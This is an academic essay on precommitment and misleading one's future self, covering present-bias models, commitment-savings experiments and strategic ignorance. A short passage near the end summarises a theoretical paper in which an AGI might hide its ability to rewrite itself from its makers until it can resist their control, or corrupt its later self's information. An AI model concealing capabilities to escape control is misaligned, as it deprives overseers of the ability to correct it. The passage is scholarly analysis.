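# Precommitment and Misleading One's Future Self

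## Why an earlier self would want to steer a later one

Precommitment, or self-binding, is an attempt to fix or steer one's own later actions. Much of it happens openly, as when a saver locks money away until December or a smoker hands the packet to a friend. Other arrangements rely on what the person will later believe. Suppose someone would rather miss a meeting months away but expects to feel obliged to go when the day comes, so they write the wrong date in their diary. By the time of the meeting, they have forgotten doing so, trust the entry, and stay at home. Writers on such cases often treat the person as two separate decision-makers, an earlier self who makes the arrangement and a later self who acts.

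The best-known example of self-binding is far older and doesn't involve deceiving the person bound. In Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin and in most of the later literature) about the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. She tells him to stop his crew's ears with wax and, if he wants to hear the song himself, to have them tie him to the mast. He repeats the warning to the crew and orders them to add more rope if he begs for release. When he signals with his brows to be let go, two of them get up and tie him tighter. Ulysses knows throughout what Circe told him and why he is tied, but the ropes still hold him. A wrong date in a diary, by contrast, works only if the person it is meant to restrain believes it.

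Ulysses is less frank with his crew. He plugs their ears with wax so that they can't hear the song, and soon afterwards he doesn't tell them about Scylla, a monster who will snatch six of them from the ship, because he fears they would stop rowing and hide in the hold. Jon Elster drew attention to the wax in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), when he revised his earlier view that a people uses a constitution to bind itself. He had come to think that the makers of constitutions mostly bind others. A later self is hard to class as self or other, because it is the same person who made the arrangement but may object to it as strongly as a stranger would.

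### How a plan can fail without any surprise

Two economists introduced precommitment to economics at almost the same time, in unrelated articles. One was Strotz (1955), whose *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* takes as its epigraph the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus is to be tied up. Strotz imagined a man who must spread a fixed stock of consumption over a number of years and who picks the plan that looks best today. He concluded that the man, if free to reconsider, will generally not keep to the plan, even when his means and desires turn out just as he foresaw.

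An earlier self may want to steer a later one because of how a person weighs the future. He may give a future pleasure more or less weight because of its calendar date or because of its distance from the present. Strotz's example is a glass of champagne next September 26. If it matters because that day is his birthday, its weight stays the same as the day approaches, but if it matters less because it is far off, its weight grows. In symbols, a person at time τ maximises the sum over all dates t of λ(t − τ) × u(t), where u(t) is the utility enjoyed at date t and λ is a discount function that depends only on the distance t − τ. As τ advances, each future date gets closer, and the relative weights of two future dates may change.

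The relative weight of two years stays the same only if λ shrinks by the same factor with each further year of delay. In Strotz's example, someone who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the decision in 1957 if, and only if, the relative importance of the two years has not changed. Strotz doubted that people are born discounting this way. He supposed that most of us overweight whatever is close, which is why resolutions to save or to stop smoking are so often set to begin next month. Such preferences are time-inconsistent, meaning that a plan that is best now will not look best when the time to act comes.

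A man who doesn't notice this about himself becomes what Strotz called a spendthrift, who keeps revising his plans in favour of the present. If he does notice, he can precommit by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. He can also choose the best plan that he will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. Strotz's examples of precommitment included savings schemes with poor rates of return and his own salary, which he chose to receive over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He was puzzled that people don't precommit more, and his explanation was that people unsure of their future tastes and opportunities have good reason to keep their options open.

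Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, arrived at the same device by studying conflict between people. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so proves nothing, but he can make an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000 the house would then cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by giving up his freedom to pay more. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory.

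A bargainer's commitment works only if the other side can see it, but self-binding doesn't need an observer. Schelling took some time to address self-binding at length. In lectures published as *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), he described deciding in the morning against dessert, a cigarette and the late film, knowing that by evening he would want all of them: "I now prefer to frustrate my later preferences." He distinguished this from ordinary changes of mood. A traveller who expects to want a film tonight normally asks for a hotel room with a television. Schelling's traveller treats that later wish as an opponent's, and so asks for a room without a television and would even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

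Schelling claimed only that people act as if they had two selves. He thought the right comparison for these selves was a strategic game. They are never present at the same time, so they can hardly negotiate, and no one can arbitrate between them. The earlier self moves first, so the later one finds the arrangements already made.

### Present bias and the project example

Economists now often use a simpler discount function than Strotz's general one. It represents present bias, the extra weight a person puts on the present, by multiplying all later costs and benefits, near or distant, by a number β below 1. *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 1999) includes a person with this bias in a small model of work and self-confidence, which is illustrated below with round numbers.

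There are three dates. At date 0, the earlier self can make arrangements. At date 1, the later self decides whether to work on a project, and working has an immediate payoff of −3. At date 2, the project has a payoff of 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The chance of success, θ, depends on the person's ability. β is one half, and there is no other discounting.

At date 1, the effort counts in full, but the payoff comes later and counts for half. Working is then worth 5θ − 3, which is positive only when θ exceeds 0.6. At date 0, effort and payoff both lie in the future, so both count for half and working is worth ½ × (10θ − 3). Halving the whole sum doesn't change its sign, so working has positive value whenever θ exceeds 0.3.

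| Chance of success θ | Value of working, seen at date 0 | Value of working, seen at date 1 | Do the selves agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.5 | −2.0 | Yes, both are against |
| 0.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 | No |
| 0.8 | +2.5 | +1.0 | Yes, both are in favour |

The two selves disagree only when θ is between 0.3 and 0.6, where the earlier self wants the work done and the later self does not want to do it. Below that range neither self wants the work done, and above it the later self does the work unprompted. The width of the range depends on present bias. At β = 1 the two thresholds coincide, and when β is below 0.3 the later self would refuse even a project that was certain to succeed.

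Whether the earlier self does anything about this depends on whether it foresees the problem. Economists call people sophisticated if they correctly foresee how their later self will choose, and naive if they don't. When θ = 0.5, a naive person at date 0 judges the project worth doing, assumes they will still think so at date 1, and makes no arrangements. A sophisticated person knows that their later self will judge the same project half a unit short of worthwhile and won't do it. At date 0 the project is worth 1 unit to them, so they would give up anything less than that to make sure it gets done.

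Naivety does more damage when there is no fixed date for the effort. Let θ be 0.8, and suppose the person can work on any day, with the payoff following a day later. Seen from today, working today is worth 1 and working tomorrow is worth 2.5. A naive person therefore puts the job off, sincerely intending to do it tomorrow, and faces the same comparison the next morning. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) studies people who must do something exactly once. It finds that naive people delay tasks that require effort now for a later reward, and that sophistication reduces the delay. When the reward is immediate, however, naive people take it too soon and sophisticated people take it even sooner, because someone who expects to give in tomorrow has less reason to hold out today. Foresight therefore does not always help a person who cannot bind their later self.

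### What an earlier self can change

Elster argued that, contrary to common sense, having more options or more knowledge is often not better. A person whose wants don't change can ignore an unattractive option, so it does them no harm. But an earlier self can't ignore an option that the later self is going to take, or a fact that the later self is going to act on.

The earlier self can try to change the later self's options, values or information. In the project with θ = 0.5, the later self values working half a unit less than idling, and each kind of change could get it to work. An immediate fine of more than half a unit for idling would make that option more expensive. Raising β above 0.6 would change the later self's values. Raising its estimate of θ above 0.6 would change its information, and that would be enough because the later self can act only on its own estimate.

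Schelling's lectures give many examples of the first two kinds. People keep liquor, sleeping pills, guns or car keys out of the house, and they choose restaurants that serve no dessert. They also take tranquillisers to keep a fear in check. At the extreme, he mentions castration and lobotomy, which permanently change what a person wants. In medicine, a patient can use a "Ulysses contract" to ask doctors in advance to override a later refusal of treatment. As for information, Bénabou and Tirole list things a person might do at date 0 to determine what they will know at date 1: ask for feedback, take a test, keep records or destroy them. They credit Carrillo and Mariotti with first showing that manipulating information can serve a time-inconsistent person as a commitment device.

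An earlier self can steer a later one without leaving it less informed. In *Picoeconomics*, Ainslie (1992) cites the ancient physician Galen, who advised anyone struggling with their passions to find someone who would point out their every error. Methods that leave the later self with less than the plain truth raise harder questions, and they differ in what they require of that self.

- **Withholding** leaves a fact out. The earlier self declines the test, or arranges never to hear the result. When a person turns down free information because of what a later self would do with it, economists speak of strategic ignorance. The later self may know perfectly well that it is in the dark.
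- **Garbling** passes on a blurred version of the truth under a fixed rule. An examiner who reports only "pass" or "fail" garbles the marks. Someone who knows where the pass mark lies can still trust the report, since a "pass" means what the rule makes it mean and is not false on average.
- **Falsifying** puts something untrue in the record, such as the wrong date in the diary. It works on a credulous later self, one that takes memories and records at face value. A suspicious later self remembers that the earlier one had a motive, and discounts what it reads.

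In practice, withholding information from a later self overlaps with lying to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes an official who destroys the records of her own illegal conduct and writes false diary entries to cover it up, expecting to forget that she has done either. Destroying the records withholds information, but it also misleads anyone who concludes from their absence that nothing happened.

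### Wanting something different and knowing something different

Two selves can disagree because they want different things or because they know different things. Strotz separated these causes. In his model, a man drops yesterday's plan because the discount function has moved, although his tastes have not changed in any unexpected way and his knowledge of the future is the same. A rough test is to tell the later self everything the earlier self knew and see whether they still disagree. Ulysses has heard Circe's warning in full and still wants to be let go. In the project example, both selves can agree that the chance of success is exactly one half and still disagree about the work. But if a walker has forgotten learning that a bridge was down, a truthful note from the earlier self is enough to resolve the disagreement.

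In some of Schelling's cases, it is hard to say whether the later self lacks knowledge or wants something different. He describes the person who will not get up when the alarm rings as their usual self "with something subtracted", unable to picture what being late will be like. Yet such a person could probably recite the consequences if asked. Schelling also asked whether the self who sets the alarm fully appreciates the discomfort of leaving a warm bed. He answered that it does, but pointed out that he was not in bed when he said so.

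The source of a disagreement between two selves does not determine the remedy. The sleeper's problem may be partly a lack of knowledge, but the usual remedy, an alarm clock on the far side of the room, changes the sleeper's options. The diary keeper's two selves want different things, and the earlier one gets its way by misleading the later one about a fact. If both selves wanted the same thing, this deception would seem useless, because a better-informed agent should be better at achieving their shared aims.

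## Binding a later self openly: constraints, penalties, rules and resolve

An earlier self that can openly hold its later self to a plan doesn't need to mislead it. The project example shows how much that ability is worth. Suppose the person doesn't yet know how likely they are to succeed. With probability 0.2 their chance of success is 0.9, and with probability 0.8 it is 0.4, so the average is 0.5. From here on, the earlier self's values leave out β, which doubles the date-0 figures in the earlier table but doesn't change any comparison.

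If something forces the later self to work, the earlier self expects a payoff of 10 × 0.5 − 3 = 2.0. The earlier self values work at 6 when ability is 0.9 and at 1 when ability is 0.4. Because it favours work in both cases, no arrangement that only affects whether the person works can be worth more than 2.0 to it.

### Removing options and charging for them

The most direct method is to take away the option of idling. This works as long as the later self can't restore the option, and even animals can learn to do it. Ainslie describes pigeons that, on almost every trial, took a small food reward at once instead of a larger one a few seconds later. He then gave them a response they could make several seconds earlier to make the small reward unavailable. Some of the birds learned to make it regularly, but not when it had no effect.

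A penalty leaves the option available but makes it less attractive. How large the penalty must be depends on what the later self knows and when that self would incur it.

| What the later self knows | Value of working to the later self | Immediate fine needed | Fine needed if it falls at date 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the average, 0.5 | −0.5 | Above 0.5 | Above 1 |
| Ability is 0.4 | −1.0 | Above 1 | Above 2 |
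| Ability is 0.9 | +1.5 | None | None |

A fine due at date 2 has to be twice as large as an immediate one because the later self gives it half weight, like any other future loss. If the fine is large enough, the later self works and never pays it, so the earlier self still gets the full 2.0.

Albers and Kraft (2017), in *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning*, prove a similar result for tasks with many steps. Penalties can reproduce the effect of any prohibition, and a designer can place them so that the person never incurs one. Penalties can also keep a present-biased person going with a smaller reward. The reward needed under the best prohibitions can be up to 1/β times as large as under the best penalties, which is twice as large when β is one half.

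Albers and Kraft approach this limit with an example that depends on the person's naivety. Someone works through a long chain of small steps and could finish at any point by taking an expensive shortcut. A small fee for entering the shortcut keeps them on the chain, because at each step they prefer to put off the shortcut and its fee until the next one. They always expect to take it soon but never do. Nobody has hidden anything from them, but such a small fee works only because they mispredict their own next move.

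A fine too small to change the later self's behavior is worse than no fine. Suppose the person knows about their bias but thinks β is 0.55 when it is 0.5. They expect an uninformed later self to fall short by 3 − 0.55 × 5 = 0.25, so they agree to an immediate fine of 0.3. The later self actually falls short by 0.5, so it idles and pays the fine. The earlier self ends up with −0.3 instead of the 0 it would have had without a fine. A fully naive person would have seen no need for a fine and lost nothing.

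Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, find that underestimating one's own bias can do much more harm than overestimating it. In their model, a person who knows their bias exactly never incurs more than 1/β times the lowest possible cost of a task, and someone who overestimates it also stays within a fixed bound. But someone who underestimates it can do as badly as a naive person, whose costs can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

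### What happens when people buy commitments

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to test demand for commitment. They offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or an amount they chose. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, but 202 clients (28.4 percent) still opened one. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed more impatience about the present than about the future were significantly more likely to open one.

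After a year, savings in the group assigned to the offer had risen by 81 percentage points more than in a control group, or by 411 pesos (about $8) more per client. This estimate is imprecise. It is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the average gain did not differ significantly from that of clients whom marketers had visited only to encourage saving. The share of clients whose savings grew was 5.6 percentage points higher than among those visited clients, which is better evidence that the account itself helped. But the account only restricted withdrawals and did not require further deposits. Half of the accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, and only 6 of the 62 clients who had set a target amount reached it within the year.

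*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2015) studied a savings account that penalised people for missing deposits. A random half of 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines were offered the account, and 27 percent of those offered it accepted. Clients agreed to regular instalments and chose the penalty, which would go to charity if they defaulted. By the clients' goal dates, the offer had raised average savings by 585 pesos relative to a control group, about four times the effect of an account that only restricted withdrawals. But 55 percent of those who opened the account defaulted, losing between 150 and 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage.

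John suspects that these people made the same mistake as the person who agreed to a fine of 0.3. Four in five clients chose the lowest penalty the bank allowed. Clients who scored higher on a measure of awareness of their own bias were less likely to take the account, and less likely to default if they did. Bad luck is a weaker explanation, because almost everyone either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the plan. John does find some support for two other explanations, over-optimism about income and conflict within the household.

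Failures like these are common in other trials. John cites an experiment by Giné and colleagues in which smokers staked their savings on passing a nicotine test after six months. The offer raised the rate of quitting by 3 percentage points, but 66 percent of those who accepted it failed the test and lost their money. Derksen and colleagues reported in 2025 that a substantial fraction of participants who chose hard commitments in a trial of HIV testing in Malawi lost their deposits. A commitment device can therefore improve the average outcome while leaving many of its users worse off.

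For more than two decades, the standard evidence on deadlines was a 2002 article by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. In one study, 99 professionals on a course wrote three short papers, and in another, 60 people proofread three texts. Some had evenly spaced deadlines imposed on them, and others set their own. The article reported that people willingly set themselves deadlines, which helped, but less than imposed ones did. The journal *Psychological Science* retracted the article on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted after sleuths find signs of data tampering* (2026).

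The evidence against the data is strong. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) examined a file of the proofreading results. Of the 20 people with a single final deadline, 18 had a "twin" who had made exactly the same number of corrections on each of the three texts. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, they found that 13 of the 49 final grades of students who set their own deadlines broke the rule that fitted all the other grades. Twelve of these deviations favoured the original paper's hypothesis. They concluded that someone had tampered with both sets of data. Ariely has said that the proofreading data cannot be trusted and that he isn't sure how this happened. Wertenbroch, who never had the data, accepted that much or all of it is false and asked for the retraction.

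Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the proofreading study with new participants. They assigned 120 people to three groups of 40, paid them $0.20 for each error they found and charged them $2 for each day they were late. In the 2024 draft, they report that 37 of the 40 people who could set their own deadlines did so for the first two texts. Neither these deadlines nor imposed ones had a detectable effect on errors found, days late or earnings. A small benefit remains possible, because only 54 people submitted all three texts and Hyndman and Bisin had chosen the sample size to detect effects as large as the original ones. In their earlier experiment with deadlines that allowed no late work, people did worse with deadlines than without. Hyndman and Bisin think these participants put the task off until the deadline was near and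 then found it harder than they had expected.

Wertenbroch distinguishes the demand for commitment from its effectiveness, and the evidence supports this distinction. Many people will restrict themselves when offered the chance, but whether the restriction helps depends on its details, which they often get wrong.

### Personal rules

A personal rule, such as never smoking before dinner, has no outside enforcer. Ainslie argues that people keep such rules because they treat each choice as a precedent, so that giving in today makes giving in tomorrow more likely. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, model this by assuming that people don't know how strong their own will is. They find out only during a craving, and later they can't recall how it felt, only what they did. A remembered lapse is then evidence of weak will, and someone who thinks their will is too weak won't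 even try the next time. Fear of giving up in this way can lead a weak-willed person to resist today.

In the project example, such a loss works like a delayed fine. Suppose that if the person remembers a lapse, they will give up on future projects worth 2.0 in all, and let λ be the probability that they remember. The later self counts the threatened loss as ½ × λ × 2.0, which equals λ. An uninformed later self needs an incentive of more than 0.5, so the rule holds only if λ is above 0.5. A diary or a set of labelled cash envelopes can therefore help without restricting anyone, because it makes lapses harder to forget. After a lapse, the person might want to lose the diary so that they forget the lapse and don't give up on future projects.

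Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Kirby and Guastello as support for the idea of precedent. The experimenters first found two sums for each participant, who preferred the smaller one today to the larger one six days later, but preferred the larger one when both were further off. They then told participants that the same choice would come up four more times and that they could choose differently each time. A third of them switched to waiting for the larger sum. When the experimenters added that the present choice was the best indication of later ones, 46 percent switched, though the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment shows that people link their choices, but not that they do so because they worry about their own willpower. Bénabou and Tirole knew of no study that had tested this directly.

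Excuses are the main weakness of personal rules. A sensible rule allows a day off for illness, which does no harm if the person can later tell real illness from pretence. If they can't, they can excuse any lapse, and in Bénabou and Tirole's model the sensible rule breaks down. Some people then lose restraint even on easy days, while others keep the rule when they shouldn't because they would see resting as a sign of weakness. Bénabou and Tirole interpret the behaviour of misers, workaholics and people with anorexia as this kind of excessive rule-keeping. Milder cases may be common. In a study by Kivetz and Simonson, about a quarter of participants chose a treat such as a massage as a prize over cash of equal or greater value, explaining that they would have spent the cash on things like rent.

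External constraints can also make personal rules harder to keep. If others always force someone to persevere, that person learns nothing about their own willpower, so they may not trust it once the constraint is gone. In the model, early constraints still help people with little confidence in their willpower, make no difference to those with a lot, and harm those in between.

### Resolutions that one declines to reopen

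The philosopher Richard Holton describes a resolution as an intention formed to withstand inclinations the person expects to have later. In his view, weakness of will is revising such an intention too readily. Temptation often changes a person's judgement as well as their desires, so someone who reconsiders at the wrong moment may sincerely conclude that giving in is best. In the project example, an uninformed later self that redoes the sum gets −0.5 and idles, so a resolution to work succeeds only if the later self acts on it without redoing the sum. Defenders of "resolute choice" hold that sticking to a plan in this way can be rational.

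Deliberately not thinking about something is hard. Ainslie suggests that people recall what they know about an activity in stages, starting from a label. If the label marks the activity as an impulse to avoid, they may stop there, since thinking further might reveal that they could act on it now. This fails when they already suspect that they could, because the suspicion alone may change their preference. It also has a drawback when it works, because a runner who never reconsiders a resolution to run every morning will keep running on an injured knee. The resolution therefore needs exceptions for important news, but a person who badly wants to stay in bed is a poor judge of what is important.

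### Changing what one will want

A later self that wanted what the earlier one wants would not need binding. In the project example, a later self that knows its ability is 0.4 works once β exceeds 0.75, compared with 0.6 for an uninformed one. People have only crude ways to change what their later selves will want. Ainslie describes stopping an emotion before it builds up, cultivating a contrary one, and taking the drug naloxone, which spoils the appetite for opiates. In experiments by Mischel and colleagues, children who had to wait for a treat did better if they thought about it in ways that didn't whet their appetite. One child advised thinking of gum stuck all over the marshmallows. Another's reason for not eating them was that they were mouldy, which comes close to misleading oneself. A person who suppresses an appetite may also lose the pleasures that depend on it.

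Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI) without these limits, one that can rewrite its own utility function. Suppose it divides any reward's value by 1 + t, where t is the number of days until the reward arrives. On Monday it compares a reward of 16 on Tuesday with one of 30 on Wednesday, values them at 8 and 10, and prefers to wait. On Tuesday the values are 16 and 15, so it takes the 16. To prevent this, the AGI can change its rule on Monday so that it divides by 1 + t + m, where m is the number of days since the change. The values on Tuesday are then still 8 and 10, so it waits.

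The new rule weights rewards by their date instead of by how far away they are, as with Strotz's birthday champagne. The later self now agrees with the plan, so it has no wish to escape it. But the rule also permanently fixes the trade-offs that the agent happened to favour on the Monday when it made the change.

Miller and Yampolskiy list reasons why an AGI might not rewrite itself. Its makers may have blocked such changes, or it may want to hide the ability from them until it is strong enough to resist their control. It could instead bind its later self, or impair it by reducing its intelligence or corrupting its information. A later self that knew of this sabotage might still follow the old plan because it trusted its predecessor's judgement more than its own. The method would fail if the later self faced situations too varied for the earlier one to plan for. The argument is purely theoretical,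 but it shows that even an agent able to edit its preferences might have reasons to manipulate what its later self knows.

### When open binding is unavailable

Constraints and penalties need an enforcer, and enforcement often has gaps. Most of the Philippine savers also bought a locked box. Only the bank had the key, but Ashraf and colleagues note that the box was easy to break. They add that a client with a target amount could have borrowed the missing sum for five minutes to release the money, though they saw no sign that anyone did. Contracts also expire, and Ainslie cites research in which fines kept people from smoking only while the contract was in force.

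The enforcer must also be able to see what the person did. A bank can see a missed deposit, and a test can detect nicotine, but hardly anyone can check whether a student concentrated. Suppose that in the project example an outsider sees only whether the project succeeded, and so can only fine the person for failure, at date 2. Working cuts an uninformed later self's chance of paying the fine from 1 to one half, and β halves the benefit again. A fine of F therefore adds only F/4 to the incentive to work, and F must exceed 2. The later self then works but still fails half the time, so the fine costs about 1 on average and the earlier self's 2.0 falls to about 1.0. If the later self knows that its ability is 0.4, the fine must exceed 5. It would cost more than 3 on average, but the work is worth only 1.

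Finally, the person may need to stay flexible. Suppose an illness on the day raises the cost of effort from 3 to 8. With an average chance of success, both selves want to rest, since even the earlier self values the work at 5 − 8 = −3. If idling is impossible, the person works and loses 3, whereas with an immediate fine of 1.1 they rest and lose only 1.1. John cites theoretical work by Amador and colleagues on savers who value both commitment and flexibility. The best contract for these savers sets a minimum amount to save in each period and lets them choose whether to save more.

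An exception for illness would avoid even the loss of 1.1 if someone could verify the illness. The Philippine bank released money early to clients who brought a hospital bill for a medical emergency or a death certificate for a death in the family. But no certificate exists for being too tired to work well, or for having found something better to do. Only the later self can say whether such a reason is real, and the earlier self wanted the constraint because it didn't trust the later self's judgement.

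## Keeping a later self uninformed or only partly informed

An earlier self that can't enforce a plan may still control what its later self finds out. It can turn down information or have it garbled. In standard decision theory there is no reason to do either, because free information never makes a person worse off in expectation.

### Why free information should not hurt

The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof of this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in Leonard Savage's work of the 1950s, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Good's theorem covers someone who must choose among several acts and could first make an observation. Making the observation must take no money, time or other resources, and must not cause the person to miss any opportunities.

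Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, explain the proof by comparing it to taxation. Suppose a government wants its citizens' total net income to be as high as possible. It will do at least as well by choosing the best tax system for each state as by choosing one system for the whole country, since it could always choose the same system everywhere. Someone who looks before choosing is in the position of the first government, because they can pick the best act for each thing they might see. In symbols, let P(p) be the probability of observing p, and EU(a | p) the expected utility of act a once the person has observed p. Then:

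value of looking first = Σ P(p) × max EU(a | p)

value of choosing now = max Σ P(p) × EU(a | p)

Each sum is over the possible observations, and each maximum is over the available acts. The first value is never smaller than the second, and the two are equal only if some single act is best whatever the person observes. Savage thought the result almost obvious, because "the person is free to ignore the observation."

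Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, lists three assumptions behind the theorem. The person must be certain to choose whatever maximises their expected utility, their preferences must stay the same, and they must update their beliefs by the standard rule of conditionalization. Present bias violates the assumption about preferences. In the project example, the later self makes the choice, and at abilities between 0.3 and 0.6 it refuses work that the earlier self wants done. The later self could ignore bad news about its ability, as Savage pointed out, but it doesn't want to.

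Game theorists have long accepted that information can harm a player. Wheeler reproduces an example by Martin Osborne in which two players earn 2 each when neither knows a certain fact. If one learns it and the other knows this, the informed player earns at most 1.5, because the other expects a different move and responds to it. A present-biased person is not quite deciding alone, because the earlier self has to anticipate the later self's move, so Osborne's view that information can't harm someone deciding alone may not apply.

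The theorem can also fail for someone whose goals never change. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who wants to enjoy a crime novel and so declines to learn who the villain is. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that people who aren't certain they will update correctly may have to refuse free and relevant evidence. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with no markings and a single hand that can point in 60 directions. A glance tells the viewer the direction only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, the viewer can't rule out 52 or 54, so an even number seems twice as likely as an odd one. A bet on "even" that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar looks attractive, but it loses. The same happens with a bet on "odd" at the same price when the hand is at an even number, so the viewer does better not to look. The example depends on a disputed view of what a glance teaches.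 The case of a present-biased person doesn't depend on that view, because the later self may understand the news perfectly and still act on it in a way that the earlier self regrets.

### Stopping before one has learned everything

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, studied a person who can consume something that may harm them later. The person doesn't know how harmful it is but can find out by sampling evidence at no cost, and can't commit to any future consumption or learning. Carrillo and Mariotti found that such a person may stop sampling while still unsure.

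*Information Nudges and Self-Control* (Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues, 2022) uses a shorter version of this model, in which the person can consume today and tomorrow. In its numerical example, consuming gives an immediate pleasure of 1 and, with probability θ, causes a harm of 3 two periods later. As in the project example, β is one half and there is no other discounting.

At an estimated risk of θ, consuming today is worth 1 − 1.5θ to today's self, who therefore consumes if θ is below 2/3. Tomorrow's self will reason the same way. But tomorrow's consumption is worth only 0.5 − 1.5θ to today's self, who would like tomorrow's self to abstain if θ is above 1/3. Consuming on both days is worth 1.5 − 3θ to today's self, which is negative if θ is above 1/2. So if θ is between 1/2 and 2/3, the person consumes on both days, although today's self would rather abstain on both. Mariotti and colleagues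 call this range the harmful-consumption trap.

Now suppose that the person puts the risk at 0.7 and abstains. A free report would change the estimate to 0.6 or 0.8, with equal probability. If it rises to 0.8, the person still abstains. If it falls to 0.6, the person consumes on both days, which today's self values at 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3. The report therefore has an expected value of −0.15, and today's self does better not to open it, because the person will abstain as long as the estimate stays at 0.7.

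Carrillo and Mariotti also found that outcomes in which a person stops learning early are strictly better for every one of the person's successive selves than the outcome in which the person learns everything. Even the selves who remain ignorant benefit, because each wants to restrain the consumption of the selves that come after it.

### Motivation and overconfidence

Bénabou and Tirole describe how ignorance can also keep a later self confident enough to work. They compare a later self that learns its ability exactly with one that knows only the average. If the average is high enough for the uninformed self to work, information can help or harm the earlier self. It stops a later self with very little ability from wasting effort, but it may lead one with middling ability to become discouraged and give up on work that the earlier self wanted done.

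Let c be the cost of effort, V the payoff from success, and F the distribution that describes the person's beliefs about their ability θ. Without other discounting, the value of information to the earlier self is I = G − L, where

G = ∫ (c − θV) dF(θ), taken over θ from 0 to c/V

L = ∫ (θV − c) dF(θ), taken over θ from c/V to c/(βV)

G is the gain from avoiding overconfidence, and L is the loss of motivation. In the project example, c is 3 and V is 10, so G covers abilities below 0.3 and L covers abilities between 0.3 and 0.6. If β were 1, the range for L would be empty and information could never hurt, as Good's theorem requires.

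Suppose the person's ability is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability. The average is 0.65, so an uninformed later self works, which the earlier self values at 6.5 − 3 = 3.5. An informed later self works only if its ability is 0.9, which is worth ½ × 6 = 3.0, so the earlier self prefers that the later self stay uninformed. Now suppose ability is 0.1 with probability 0.4 and 1.0 with probability 0.6. The average is 0.64, so an uninformed later self again works, for a value of 3.4. An informed one works only if success is certain, which is worth 0.6 × 7 = 4.2, so the earlier self prefers that the later self be informed.

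| Possible abilities | Value of ignorance | Value of knowledge | Gain G | Loss L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or 0.9, equally likely | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 (probability 0.4) or 1.0 (probability 0.6) | 3.4 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Whether a person should take the test depends on what the bad news would be. Their overall confidence is not enough to determine this, because the averages are almost the same in the two cases. If the person learns that their ability is 0.1, both selves agree that they should stop, but if they learn that it is 0.4, only the later self wants to stop.

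### Why confident people may refuse to find out

Bénabou and Tirole conclude that, among people who would work if uninformed, if one person prefers not to know their ability, so does anyone with more initial self-confidence. One might instead expect insecure people to be the ones who avoid tests. Under the paper's strict definition, one person is more self-confident than another if the ratio of the probability the first assigns to an ability level to the probability the second assigns to it rises with ability.

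The later self would work without the news, so the news changes its behaviour only if its ability turns out to be below 0.6. The earlier self benefits from the news only if the average ability in those cases is below 0.3. Greater confidence shifts probability from low abilities to higher ones, which also raises the average among the cases below 0.6.

For example, two people might each have an ability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The less confident one gives these abilities probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, while the more confident one gives them 0.05, 0.1 and 0.85. The less confident person takes the test because they value knowledge at 4.2 and ignorance at 4.0. The more confident person refuses it because they value knowledge at 5.1 and ignorance at 5.2. If the more confident person gets bad news, they will probably learn that their ability is 0.5, which would discourage their later self from work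 that is still worth doing.

People with very low or very high confidence don't follow this pattern. Someone whose confidence is too low for the later self to work has no motivation to lose, so the earlier self can only gain from a test. Bénabou and Tirole expect such people to seek feedback eagerly. Someone certain that their ability is above 0.6 will work whatever the test shows, so they have no reason to take or avoid it. Bénabou and Tirole report that the psychological evidence somewhat favors the view that people with high self-esteem are more defensive than people with low self-esteem, but that it isn't conclusive.

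### Self-handicapping

A person who can't avoid a test can sometimes make its result meaningless. Someone who drinks the night before an exam can blame a poor mark on the drink. Psychologists call this self-handicapping. Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments in which people with fragile self-confidence chose to take a drug that impairs performance before an intelligence test. They also mention people who prepare badly or set goals they are almost sure to miss.

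In their model, self-handicapping is a way to avoid learning one's ability. The person chooses between an efficient action that fully reveals their ability and an inefficient one that reveals nothing. When ability is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.9, ignorance is worth 0.5 more than knowledge. That benefit lies in the future, so at date 0 the person gives it half weight and will self-handicap if the immediate loss is less than 0.25. A stronger present bias makes self-handicapping more likely, because there is more motivation to protect.

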